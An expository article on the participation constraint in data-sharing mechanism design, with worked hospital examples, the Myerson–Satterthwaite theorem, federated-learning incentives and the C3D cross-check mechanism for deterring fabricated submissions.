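# Individual rationality in data-sharing mechanisms: requiring that no participant does worse than working alone

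## Why participation has to be worth it

Individual rationality, also called the participation constraint, is a requirement in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who pursue their own interests and know things that others do not. A set of rules meets the requirement if nobody who takes part does worse than she would have done by staying out. When hospitals, firms or laboratories pool their data, the constraint requires that each do at least as well as it could by collecting its own data and learning from that alone.

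Suppose four hospitals want to estimate the average effect of the same treatment. Each measurement has variance σ² = 100 and costs the hospital that takes it c = 1, in the same units as squared error. A hospital that averages n measurements has an expected squared error of 100/n, and it wants to minimize its penalty, which is this error plus its measurement costs. A hospital working alone does best with ten measurements, which give it an error of 10 and a cost of 10, for a penalty of 20. The tenth measurement lowers the error by 1.11, which is more than its cost of 1, but an eleventh would lower it by only 0.91.

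Copying data costs almost nothing, so a measurement that one hospital paid for can improve all four estimates. The group should therefore take more measurements in total than a single hospital would take alone. The best total is twenty, because one more would cost 1 and lower the four errors by a combined 0.95. If each hospital takes five measurements and all of them share, each has an error of 5 and a cost of 5, for a penalty of 10, half of what it reaches alone. The gain grows with the size of the group. If a hundred hospitals took one measurement each and shared them, each hospital's penalty would fall to 2.

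But some ways of dividing the work leave a hospital worse off than working alone. Suppose one hospital took all twenty measurements and handed out copies. The social penalty, which is the sum of the four hospitals' penalties, would be 40, as in the equal pool, but that hospital's own penalty would be 25. It would do better to leave, take ten measurements and keep them to itself.

| Arrangement | Measurements | Penalty of each hospital | Social penalty |
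|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 10 each | 20 | 80 |
| Equal pool | 5 each | 10 | 40 |
| One hospital measures for all | 20 by one hospital | 25 for that hospital, 5 for the others | 40 |
| Equal pool with one free-rider | 5 each by three hospitals | 6.67 for the free-rider, 11.67 for the others | 41.67 |

### What the rules have to achieve

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, treat this situation as a game among m participants. A designer publishes a mechanism, a set of rules that take in the data each participant submits and determine what she receives in return, which may be the others' data, a noisier copy of them, or a finished estimate. Each participant then chooses a strategy, which covers how many points n_i to collect, what to submit once she has seen them, and how to turn everything she holds into an estimate. She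 can submit something other than what she collected, because the designer sees only the submission. The designer also recommends a strategy to each participant. The recommended strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no participant can lower her penalty by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs.

Chen and colleagues judge a mechanism by three requirements, and the hospitals give an example of each.

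- **Individual rationality.** No participant has a higher penalty under the recommended strategies than her outside option, which is what she gets if she does not take part. In the example, no hospital may end up above 20.
- **Nash incentive compatibility.** The recommended strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so that no hospital gains by measuring less than its share, or by submitting altered results, while the other three do as the designer advises.
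- **Efficiency.** The social penalty is as low as any rules could make it if everyone complied, which for the four hospitals means 40.

A mechanism can easily satisfy some of these properties but not others. The equal pool is efficient and individually rational, but a hospital that takes no measurements still receives the fifteen taken by the other hospitals, and its penalty drops from 10 to 6.67. This free-riding means the equal pool is not incentive compatible. If the rules are that nobody shares anything, no hospital has a reason to cheat or does worse than it would alone, but the social penalty stays at 80. The plan in which one hospital measures for all would be efficient if followed, but that hospital would refuse it.

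### Where the constraint comes from

A designer who can compel people to take part doesn't need a participation constraint, but most designers lack that power. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* gives the example of an auction: if losing bidders had to pay the seller a large sum, bidders would not come. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) interprets the constraint as representing property, meaning what each person owns at the start and can keep without trading. For a hospital, that is the freedom to take its own measurements and keep the results.

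The constraint entered the theory together with incentive compatibility, and the two conflicted from the start. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, credits Leonid Hurwicz with the first proof of this conflict, in 1972. He showed that in a standard exchange economy, no rules can make honesty each person's best choice whatever the others do, ensure that nobody loses by taking part, and also guarantee a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

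Later work traced part of the difficulty to people's freedom to refuse. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet constructed a fully efficient mechanism by requiring only that telling the truth be best on average. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, some people who already know their own preferences would rather not take part in it, so it works only where participation is compulsory. In 1990 George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite found that when participation is voluntary and decisions must be unanimous, the probability that a group funds a shared project tends to zero as the group grows. The Academy illustrates this with French villages, which required unanimity to enclose fields and drain marshes and did both much later than English villages, where unanimity wasn't required.

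One person's use of pooled data takes nothing from anyone else's, and the same is true of a drained marsh. But a farmer who refuses to pay for the drains still gets drier land, whereas the designer of a data-sharing mechanism can withhold the pooled data from a hospital that doesn't join. This makes voluntary participation easier to secure for data than for drainage.

### What a participant knows when she decides

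The meaning of "no worse off" can depend on when the participant makes the comparison, and economists distinguish three moments. Suppose that measurements cost some hospitals more than others, and that only hospital i knows its cost c_i.

Under ex ante participation, a hospital decides before it learns even its own cost. It joins if it expects to do at least as well as it would alone, averaging over all the costs it might have. Under interim participation, a hospital knows its own cost but not the others'. Joining must be worthwhile on average over the others' possible costs, whatever the hospital's own cost is. This is stricter because a high-cost hospital can no longer average in the cases where its cost would have been low. Ex post participation is stricter still, requiring that joining be worthwhile for every combination of costs, so that no hospital regrets its decision once all the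 costs are public.

In the model of Chen and colleagues, every participant has the same cost and everyone knows it, so these distinctions do not apply. Individual rationality still compares expected penalties, so a mechanism can satisfy it even if an unlucky set of measurements leaves a hospital with a worse estimate than it would have had alone.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The best-known proof that voluntary participation, truthfulness and efficiency can conflict concerns the sale of a single object. Myerson works through a small version in which the object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $20 or $100 to a possible buyer. Each person knows only her own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Trade would benefit both unless the owner's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20.

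A mediator might ask both for their values and set the price halfway between them. An owner who values the object at $0 would then earn $30 on average by being honest and $45 by claiming to value it at $80. To remove the temptation, the mediator can offer eager traders better prices. Let y be the price when an owner with value $0 meets a buyer with value $20 and, by symmetry, let 100 − y be the price when an owner with value $80 meets a buyer with value $100. If these trades are certain to happen, the owner with value $0 does at least as well by being honest only when y is at least 25. But a buyer who values the object at $20 will not pay $25. The price can be at most $20, and at that price the mediator can keep the eager owner honest only by letting one in six of these trades fail. Across all meetings, one in twelve ends without a trade that would have helped both people.

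Whether people participate depends on when they decide. With y = 25, every useful trade goes through. Before learning her own value, each person expects to gain $17.50, against $16.67 under the plan that loses some trades, so both would sign up ex ante. At the interim stage, a buyer who knows that her value is $20 expects to lose $2.50, so she declines.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved the general result for any owner and buyer whose private values are independent and spread continuously over overlapping ranges. No trading rules can simultaneously make honest reporting an equilibrium, give each trader a non-negative expected gain whatever her value, and move the object to the buyer exactly when she values it more than the owner does. The theorem assumes a balanced budget, meaning that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.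 It also covers haggling and every other bargaining procedure, because any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent mechanism in which both sides report honestly.

The subsidy needed depends on how the two traders' values are distributed. When both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives a minimum subsidy of 1/6, which equals the entire expected gain from efficient trade. Efficient rules that keep both sides honest must give each trader, on average, the whole gain from the exchange, so the two together receive twice what the trade produces, and the subsidy has to cover the difference. Without a subsidy, the best rules allow trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which preserves about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

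Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves give an exception to the theorem. If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, all equally likely, the rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" meets all the conditions that the theorem shows to be incompatible in the cases it covers. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however much she already has, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* constructs an efficient mechanism in a setting without that assumption. Moving from interim to ex post participation generally adds no further loss, as *Ex ante efficient, ex post individually rational trade* shows by constructing suitable payment rules.

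Initial ownership also matters. If the person whose value is $20 or $100 owns the object in Myerson's example, the mediator need only propose a price of $50 and let either side decline. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, find that ownership matters in a similar way with two different assets. When one person owns both, efficient trade is possible if the assets are substitutes and impossible if they are complements. The reverse is true when each person owns one. Changing what people keep if they refuse can create the conflict or remove it, even when their preferences stay the same. This gives the designer of a data pool reason to establish exactly what each participant could do alone.

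### When the reward is data

In an auction or a sale, participants can compensate each other with money. Data-sharing mechanisms usually reward participants with better data or a better model instead, so Chen and colleagues place their work with the design of matching markets and kidney exchanges, which also do without payments. Without money, a designer has fewer ways to fix a plan that some participants would reject. In the earlier plan where one hospital carries out all twenty measurements, if the other three could each pay it 5, all four would have a penalty of 10 and the plan would be acceptable to everyone. Because they can't, the designer has to divide the measurements among the hospitals.

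Punishment also works differently than in an auction, where the auctioneer can fine a bidder and someone else can use the money. A data-sharing mechanism punishes a hospital by withholding data or adding noise to it, and nobody gains the accuracy that the hospital loses.

For these reasons, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not carry over directly to data pools. It is about people who hide how much they value an object, whereas a hospital in a pool can hide how much it measured and what it found. The conflict also does not always arise. Chen and colleagues show that if the hospitals were unable to invent or alter data, a simple rule would satisfy all three requirements by giving a hospital the others' data only if it submits its full share, which is five measurements in the example.

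The reward for taking part can also be a trained model. Federated learning trains one model on the data of many participants while the raw data stay where they are. Each participant computes updates to the model from her own data, and a central server combines the updates. She gets the shared model in return, so taking part is worth her while only if that model serves her better than one she could train alone.

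## The best a participant can do alone

To check that a mechanism leaves nobody worse off, a designer needs to know what each participant could achieve alone. Chen and colleagues work this out for estimating the mean of a normal distribution, one of the simplest problems in statistics.

### The normal-mean model

Each participant can draw independent samples from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Participants know σ² and the cost c of a sample but have no prior information about μ. A participant working alone chooses how many samples n to collect and an estimator, the rule that turns her samples into an estimate of μ. Her penalty is her expected squared error plus cn.

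The expected error of an estimator can depend on the true value of μ. Suppose a participant collects nothing and always answers 7. If μ happens to be 7, her penalty is zero and no mechanism could improve on that, but she would have no reason to pick 7 unless she already knew μ. Chen and colleagues therefore judge every strategy by its worst case, the largest expected squared error over all possible values of μ. Always answering 7 then has an infinite penalty, because μ could be arbitrarily far from 7. The average of n samples has an expected squared error of σ²/n whatever μ is, and no other estimator has a lower worst case, so a participant working alone does best to use the average.

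She still has to choose n, and she wants the value that minimizes

σ²/n + cn.

The derivative of this expression is −σ²/n² + c, which is zero when n = σ/√c. The second derivative, 2σ²/n³, is positive, so this is a minimum. At that point the error σ²/n and the collection cost cn both equal σ√c, so her standalone penalty is 2σ√c.

With σ = 10 and c = 0.01, a participant working alone does best by collecting σ/√c = 10/0.1 = 100 samples, which gives her a penalty of 2. Collecting half or twice as many raises the penalty to 2.5.

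| Samples | Error | Collection cost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |

The same formula gives the ten measurements and the penalty of 20 for each of the four hospitals, whose measurements cost 1 each. That is a hundred times the cost in the table, but the penalty is only ten times higher because each hospital responds by collecting a tenth as much data.

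Individual rationality can now be written as an inequality. Let M be the mechanism, s the recommended strategies of all the participants, and p_i(M, s) the penalty of participant i when everyone follows them. The mechanism is individually rational if, for every i,

p_i(M, s) ≤ 2σ√c.

The standalone penalty on the right-hand side of the inequality, 2σ√c, does not depend on the mechanism or on the other participants. A mechanism that leaves a participant with exactly this penalty satisfies the inequality, even though she gains nothing from taking part. When m participants with equal costs share the work equally and all comply, each has a penalty of 2σ√(c/m), which is lower than the standalone penalty by a factor of √m. In a large pool, a designer can therefore add a lot of noise or withhold a lot of data before anyone would prefer to leave.

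### What a participant already knows

A hospital often has some idea of how well a treatment works before it measures anything. The Bayesian approach represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over μ, and averages the error over the prior instead of taking the worst case. Chen and colleagues point out that the main ideas of their proofs carry over to this setting.

A participant's prior knowledge changes her benchmark. If her prior is a normal distribution with variance ℓ², it improves her estimate as much as σ²/ℓ² free samples would, so her error after collecting n samples is σ²/(n + σ²/ℓ²). She therefore collects σ²/ℓ² fewer samples, which lowers her standalone penalty to 2σ√c − cσ²/ℓ². With σ = 10, c = 0.01 and ℓ² = 4, the prior is worth 25 samples, so she collects 75 and has a penalty of 1.75. A designer who wrongly assumes that she has no prior knowledge would set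 her benchmark at 2 and might accept a mechanism that gives her a penalty of 1.9, which is worse than the 1.75 she can get alone. With the same σ and c but ℓ² of 1 or less, she collects nothing, answers with the mean of her prior and has a penalty of ℓ².

### Several quantities to estimate

*Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to participants who want to estimate several means and have different costs. A participant pays c_k for each sample of quantity k, and her penalty is the sum of her squared errors plus everything she spends. Samples of one quantity reveal nothing about another, so she can treat each quantity as a separate problem of the kind already solved. She collects σ/√c_k samples of each quantity k, and her standalone penalty is 2σ times the sum of the √c_k.

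In one example with a single quantity and σ = 10, three participants have costs of 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per sample. Working alone, they would collect about 55, 39 and 32 samples and have penalties of 3.63, 5.14 and 6.32. The participant with the lowest cost has the lowest penalty when working alone, so she is the hardest to satisfy.

With several quantities, the constraint applies to the total penalty, so a participant can do worse on one quantity than she would alone if she gains enough on the others. Suppose hospital A pays 0.01 for a sample of the first quantity and 0.04 for a sample of the second, and hospital B's costs are reversed. Alone, each has a penalty of 2 + 4 = 6. If each instead collects 141 samples of the quantity it can sample more cheaply and they exchange copies, each has an error of 0.71 on each quantity and a total cost of 1.41, for a penalty of 2.83. Hospital A's penalty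 for the first quantity rises from 2 to 2.12, but its penalty for the second falls from 4 to 0.71.

### When the goal is an accurate model

A participant who wants to train a model usually cares about its accuracy. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, give her a utility of a(n) − cn, where a(n) is the accuracy, between 0 and 1, of a model trained on n samples. They assume that accuracy is zero up to some amount of data and then rises by less with each additional sample.

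If she trains alone, she collects data until one more sample would add less accuracy than it costs, so that the slope of a(n) equals c. She can also do nothing, which gives her a utility of zero, so she does not attempt the task if even the best positive amount of data would leave her below zero. A participant in the normal-mean model always collects some data, because her penalty without any is infinite, which makes some sampling worthwhile at any finite cost.

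Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate this with the accuracy function

a(n) = a_opt − 2√(k/n),

or zero where this is negative. Here a_opt is the best accuracy that any amount of data could achieve and k measures how difficult the task is. The slope is √k/n^(3/2), and setting it equal to c gives n = k^(1/3)/c^(2/3). At this n, the shortfall from a_opt is 2(kc)^(1/3) and the collection cost is (kc)^(1/3), so her utility is

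a_opt − 3(kc)^(1/3).

The task is worth attempting alone only if this is at least zero. That requires (kc)^(1/3) ≤ a_opt/3, and cubing both sides gives c ≤ a_opt³/(27k). The paper gives the limit as a_opt³/(3k), which is nine times the correct value.

With a_opt = 0.9 and k = 10, the correct limit on the cost per sample is 0.0027, but the printed one is 0.0243. A participant whose samples cost 0.01 each falls between the two and does better to collect nothing. She would need 4k/a_opt², or about 49, samples before her accuracy rose above zero (the paper prints this amount as 4a_opt²/k). Those samples would cost her 0.49, and each one after that would cost more than it added in accuracy. If each sample cost 0.001, she would collect 215 samples, reach an accuracy of 0.47 and have a utility of 0.25.

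She collects about 111 samples when the cost is just below the limit of 0.0027, and none when it is just above. Regulation can greatly lower the limit. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company whose model has no value until it is accurate enough to pass a safety test. Subtracting a required accuracy of 0.6 in the formula above has the same effect as lowering a_opt from 0.9 to 0.3. The limit is proportional to the cube of a_opt, so it falls by a factor of 27, to 0.0001.

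*Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds a function that converts accuracy into money. A more accurate coding model, for instance, might let a firm hire fewer engineers. The paper defines the outside option as the highest profit a participant could make by training alone, and proves that lowering a participant's costs never lowers this profit. Karimireddy and colleagues prove the same for their utility. In all these models, the participants who can collect data most cheaply for a pool also have the best alternatives to joining it.

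### Participants who cannot work alone

Some participants can't collect the data they need. A hospital, for example, may have no patients with a certain disease. Clinton and colleagues represent this as an infinite cost, which makes the hospital's standalone penalty infinite too.

A hospital that cannot measure one of the quantities has an infinite penalty when working alone. Any finite penalty is better, so the constraint gives the hospital no protection, even if it could estimate every other quantity well by itself. Suppose it can measure one quantity at a cost of 0.01 per sample, which would give it a penalty of 2 if that were the only quantity it had to estimate, but cannot measure a second. A mechanism could require it to take 10,000 measurements of the first quantity, at a cost of 100, send back a very poor estimate of the second, and still count as individually rational.

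A real hospital would refuse and do without the second estimate. The benchmark is infinite because squared error has no upper limit and the participant has no idea where μ lies. If the hospital had a prior for the second quantity with variance 4, its standalone penalty would be 2 + 4 = 6, and the constraint would rule out the plan. In the accuracy model, a participant who cannot collect anything has a utility of zero alone, and she too would reject any arrangement that left her with negative utility. How the designer measures error therefore determines whether the constraint protects the participants who depend most on the pool at all.

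### Data already collected

Many organizations that consider pooling data collected it years ago for other reasons. What they paid is a sunk cost, which they cannot recover whether or not they join. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) accordingly leaves collection costs out of the constraint. It requires that each participant receive a model at least as valuable as one trained on her own data, and it measures value by how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

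In the normal-mean model, a hospital that already has 100 samples has an error of 1 on its own. The 1 it spent on collecting them is the same whether or not it joins, so the mechanism must give it an error of at most 1. If the designer only required the error to be at most 2, the original benchmark, the mechanism could return an estimate with an error of 1.8, which is worse than the hospital's own. If the hospital has only 60 samples, its best plan alone is to collect 40 more. Its penalty from that point on is an error of 1 plus a cost of 0.4 for the new samples.

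More data never lowers a model's value on Sim and colleagues' measure, so giving everyone the model trained on the whole pool always satisfies their constraint. That stops being true if the participants compete. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, also study firms that already hold their data, but compare each firm's profit with what it would earn if nobody shared. Profit in their model is market share multiplied by precision, the chance of making a sale to a customer who visits. Suppose two firms have precisions of 0.8 and 0.4 and split the market in proportion to precision. Their profits are 0.53 and 0.13. If pooling all their data raises both precisions to 0.85, they split the market equally and each earns 0.425. The larger firm now has a better model but a lower profit, so it would refuse.

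To protect privacy, a hospital might add random noise to the records it shares while keeping the exact records for itself. The benchmark could then be a model trained on either version. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) considers a stronger constraint, which requires each participant's reward to be at least as good as a model trained on her exact data. This can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose four hospitals each have 100 samples with variance 100 and add noise with variance 500 to each sample. Combining all the noisy samples gives an estimate with an error of 1.5, but each hospital can get an error of 1 from its own exact data.

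A mediator could instead send each hospital the others' noisy data to combine with its own exact data, which would lower the hospital's error to 0.67. But the hospital's reward would then no longer depend on the quality of the data it submitted, so it would have less reason to submit good data. The stronger constraint is unnecessary for a participant who would add the noise even when training alone.

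### Costs of joining

In *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2023), each participant already has her data but incurs a fixed cost if she joins, which covers enrollment, communication and loss of privacy. She joins only if the improvement in her model is worth at least this cost.

When joining has a fixed cost, a participant's decision depends on how many others she expects to join. Suppose five hospitals each have 100 samples and joining costs 0.7. A hospital alone has an error of 1, and a pool of all five has an error of 0.2. The gain of 0.8 exceeds the cost, so all five would stay. In a pool of three, the gain is only 0.67, so each would do better alone. No hospital joins if it expects the others to stay out. Hu and colleagues show that in such cases a server needs to pay participants only until the pool is large enough to keep growing without payments.

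Wang and colleagues observe that economists can also treat the outside option as a fixed cost of joining, because a participant who joins gives up the profit she would have made alone. Fixed costs of working alone, such as buying computers to train a model, have the opposite effect to enrollment fees, because they lower the value of her outside option and make her easier to satisfy.

### Data markets

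Some people who collect data have no use for it themselves. If they stay out of a data market, they collect nothing and earn nothing, so their benchmark is zero profit. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) uses this benchmark for an auction in which participants bid to be paid for taking part in training.

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, apply individual rationality to both sides of a market. Contributors collect samples from a normal distribution, and a broker sells the samples to buyers who want to estimate its mean, μ. Individual rationality requires that a contributor's expected payment at least cover her costs and that a buyer's expected price not exceed what the data are worth to her. The broker must also pay out exactly what he takes in. The model again takes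 the worst case over μ, because a contributor who knew μ could submit copies of it without collecting any samples and sell them as excellent data.

The broker asks the cheapest contributor for all the samples but one, and the second cheapest for the last one, which he uses as a check. Suppose their samples cost 0.01 and 0.03 each, the best total is 100 samples, and ten buyers each value an estimate from 100 samples at 0.5. In the version that maximizes total welfare, each buyer's expected price is 0.5, so she gains nothing. The two contributors receive expected payments of 4.93 and 0.07, against costs of 0.99 and 0.03. Everyone does at least as well as the benchmark of zero, and the only loss compared with a market of honest contributors is the extra 0.02 for the checking sample. The conflict that Myerson and Satterthwaite found between participation and efficiency does not arise because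 the broker knows the contributors' costs and the buyers' valuations.

These figures are averages, but the actual payments vary widely. To discourage fabrication, the broker lowers a contributor's payment in proportion to the squared difference between the two contributors' averages, one of which is a single sample. With σ = 10, the payment to the cheapest contributor is about 104 minus 0.98 times the squared difference. About three times in ten it is negative, and she owes the broker money. Her participation is rational in expectation, but a contributor who could not afford such losses would have good reason to stay out.

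The benchmark of zero also assumes that buyers cannot collect data themselves. If a buyer could take her own samples at 0.01 each, and her penalty were her squared error plus her spending, she could get it down to 2 without the market. She would then buy only if the price plus her remaining squared error were at most 2.

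## Why the constraint does not secure honest contribution, and a mechanism that does

The equal pool of four hospitals was individually rational, yet a hospital could gain by taking no measurements. Plain pooling, in which each participant receives everything the others submit, has the same weakness in larger groups, where it does more damage.

Suppose there are 25 participants, with σ = 10 and c = 0.01, so that each would collect 100 points alone and have a penalty of 2. The plan with the lowest social penalty has each of them collect σ/√(cm) = 20 points. The pool then holds 500 points, and each participant has an error of 0.2 and a cost of 0.2, for a penalty of 0.4, a fifth of the standalone penalty.

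A participant who collects nothing still receives the other 480 points. Her error is 100/480, or 0.21, and she has no collection cost, so her penalty is about half what it would be if she collected her share. Collecting her 20 points would have cost her 0.2 and lowered her own error by less than 0.01. Almost all the benefit of those points would have gone to the other 24 participants.

Chen and colleagues show that a participant gains from collecting another point only while it lowers her own error by more than c, which stops once the pool holds σ/√c = 100 points, whoever collected them. In equilibrium, the 25 participants together therefore collect no more data than one of them would have collected alone. If they divide the work equally, each collects 4 points and has an error of 1 and a cost of 0.04. The resulting penalty of 1.04 is well below the 2 of working alone, but it is 2.6 times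 the 0.4 that everyone could have had.

Any other division of the 100 points is also an equilibrium. In the most unequal one, a single participant collects everything and has a penalty of 2, the same as if she worked alone, while the others each have a penalty of 1. No one's penalty exceeds 2, so plain pooling satisfies individual rationality at all of its equilibria as well as at the recommended plan. The social penalty at these equilibria is (m + 1)σ√c, compared with a minimum of 2σ√(cm). The ratio of the two grows with the number of participants, from 2.6 for 25 to 5 for 100 and almost 16 for 1,000.

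### Counting points invites fabrication

Giving the others' data only to participants who submit at least 20 points does not secure honest contribution. A participant can submit 20 invented numbers without collecting any data, receive the 480 real points in return and leave her inventions out when she computes her estimate. Her penalty is again 0.21. The others cannot tell which numbers are invented, so they are worse off than if she had submitted nothing. If the average of her inventions is 10 units away from μ, everyone else's estimate shifts by 0.4 and their error rises from 0.2 to 0.35. If it is 100 units away, their error is about 16.

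Inspecting the submitted data more closely doesn't solve the problem, because a participant can use a few real points to fabricate the rest. She might collect two points, use their average as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 100, and draw 20 points from it. The result has the spread and shape of a real sample, but its average has an expected squared error of 55, compared with 5 for 20 real points. The federated-learning mechanism of Karimireddy and colleagues rewards participants for the quantity of data they submit, so it too works only if nobody fabricates data.

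### When incentive compatibility guarantees participation

A designer who solves the problem of honest contribution often secures participation at the same time. Let s* be the recommended strategies, and let (s_i, s*₋ᵢ) be the situation in which participant i uses some other strategy s_i while everyone else complies. Nash incentive compatibility requires that

p_i(M, s*) ≤ p_i(M, (s_i, s*₋ᵢ)) for every strategy s_i.

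She can collect σ/√c points, submit nothing, ignore what the mechanism returns and average her own points. Her penalty is then 2σ√c, whatever the others do. The inequality applies to this strategy too, so p_i(M, s*) ≤ 2σ√c, which is individual rationality.

The argument holds only if a participant who joins can still do everything she could have done alone, at no extra cost. A compulsory minimum contribution takes away that freedom. Suppose a contract, enforced by auditors, obliges each of the 25 participants to collect and share at least 250 points. Participants may not collect fewer and would not gain by collecting more, so the recommendation to collect 250 is incentive compatible. But each participant's penalty is then 2.52, and she would rather work alone.

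The argument also fails if the mechanism imposes its own estimate or model, as a federated-learning server does when it installs a model on participants' devices. Suppose a server gives everyone the average of all submissions and adds noise with variance 3 to protect privacy. The noise doesn't depend on what anyone submits, so collecting 4 points each is still an equilibrium, as in plain pooling. But the penalty is now 4.04. A participant would prefer the average of 100 points of her own, but the mechanism doesn't let her use it.

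Submitting data can also do harm, for instance by exposing patients' records. A participant can avoid this harm if the rules let her join without submitting anything. If she must open her records when she joins, and she counts the loss of privacy as a harm of 1, her penalty under the equal division in plain pooling is 2.04.

Finally, the equilibrium has to be exact. If following the recommendations leaves a participant's penalty up to 5 per cent above the lowest she could reach by departing from them, the argument shows only that her penalty is at most 2.1.

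The converse does not hold. In the plain pool, the plan of 20 points each satisfies individual rationality by a wide margin, but every participant would gain by departing from it.

### Checking submissions against the others' data

If the designer knew μ, she could judge a submission by how far its average was from μ. For 20 honest points, the expected squared distance is σ²/20 = 5. For a participant who invented numbers without collecting data, it could be arbitrarily large. The designer doesn't know μ, but if the other participants are honest, she can use their data in its place.

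If the designer can use money, she can turn this comparison into a fine, as the broker does in the data market of Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy. Another version of their paper, *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025), shows how the size of the fine determines how much data a contributor collects. If the fine is d times the squared difference between the contributor's average and the others', its expected value is dσ²/n plus a term that the contributor cannot influence, so the contributor chooses n to minimize dσ²/n + cn. This is the problem of a participant working alone, with dσ² in place of σ², and its solution is n = σ√(d/c). The designer can therefore obtain any amount of data by choosing d. For example, when σ = 10 and c = 0.01, setting d = 0.04 makes 20 points the best choice.

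For settings without payments, Chen and colleagues replace the fine with noise in a mechanism they call C3D ("Cross-Check and Corrupt based on Difference"). It works as follows for a pool of more than four participants.

1. Participant i collects a dataset X_i and submits a dataset Y_i, which may differ from it. The designer recommends collecting σ/√(cm) points, which is 20 in the example, and submitting them unchanged.
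2. The mechanism gathers the 480 points that the others submitted and draws 20 of them at random. These form a check set, Z_i.
3. It computes the difference between the average of Y_i and the average of Z_i, squares it and multiplies it by a constant α². The result is a noise variance, η_i².
4. It adds independent normal noise with variance η_i² to each of the remaining 460 points, which turns them into a noisy set, Z_i′.
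5. It returns Z_i without noise, Z_i′ with noise, and the value of η_i².
6. The participant estimates μ with a weighted average of X_i, Z_i and Z_i′, in which each point's weight is the inverse of its variance.

A clean point has variance σ² and a noisy one has variance σ² + η_i², so the recommended estimate is

[Σ(X_i, Z_i)/σ² + Σ(Z_i′)/(σ² + η_i²)] ÷ [(|X_i| + |Z_i|)/σ² + |Z_i′|/(σ² + η_i²)],

where Σ is the sum of the points in the sets named and |X_i| is the number of points in X_i. The formula in the main text of the paper has a slip in the denominator, where it counts X_i and Z_i′ at full weight instead of X_i and Z_i. The weights then no longer add up to one, and with a typical amount of noise the estimate in the example would come out at about a quarter of its proper size. The proof in the appendix uses the correct version.

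In the example, α² is about 28.3. The averages of two honest sets of 20 points typically differ by about 3 by chance. A difference of exactly 3 gives a noise variance of 255, so each noisy point has a variance of 355 and is worth 0.28 of a clean one. The 460 noisy points are then worth 130 clean ones. Adding the participant's own 20 points and the 20 in the check set gives her the equivalent of 170 clean points, for an error of 0.59. If she invents a submission whose average is 20 away from that of the check set, the 460 points are worth only 4 clean ones.

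### Why collecting 20 honest points is the best reply

Under plain pooling, a participant's extra data helps her only by adding to a pool that is already large. In C3D, it also brings her average closer to that of the check set, which reduces the noise in the other 460 points. If the others follow the recommendations, and n* = σ/√(cm) is the recommended amount of data, a participant who collects n points and submits them honestly has a penalty of

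E[1 / ((m − 2)n*/(σ² + α²(σ²/n + σ²/n*)x²) + (n + n*)/σ²)] + cn,

where x is a standard normal variable that represents the luck of the comparison. The table compares this with plain pooling when the other 24 participants each submit 20 honest points.

| Points she collects | Penalty in plain pooling | Penalty in C3D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (invented submission in C3D) | 0.21 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
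| 10 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

The penalty of 5 for a participant without data comes from the worst case over μ. Her invented numbers could be so far from the truth that the noisy points become worthless, leaving her with only the 20 clean points in the check set.

To prove that the recommended strategies form an equilibrium, Chen and colleagues first hold n fixed and ask what a participant should submit. Her submission affects her own error only through the noise, which depends on how far the average of her submission is from the average of the check set. Her best guess of the check set's average is the average of her own data. If she shifts her submission away from that guess, a large difference between the two averages becomes more likely and her error rises.

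To make this precise when μ could be anything, the proof temporarily gives μ a normal prior with variance ℓ². For any prior, the lowest average error a participant can reach is a lower bound on the lowest worst-case error. As ℓ grows, this bound rises toward the error of the recommended strategy, so no other submission or estimate can have a smaller worst-case error. For any finite ℓ, the participant does best to shrink her data slightly toward the prior's mean before submitting them, but this shrinkage disappears as ℓ grows.

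Participants still have to choose n. The penalty is a convex function of n with a single lowest point, and the designer chooses α to put that point at n*. If α were smaller, the noise would be too mild a punishment and participants would collect fewer than 20 points, while a larger α would lead them to collect more.

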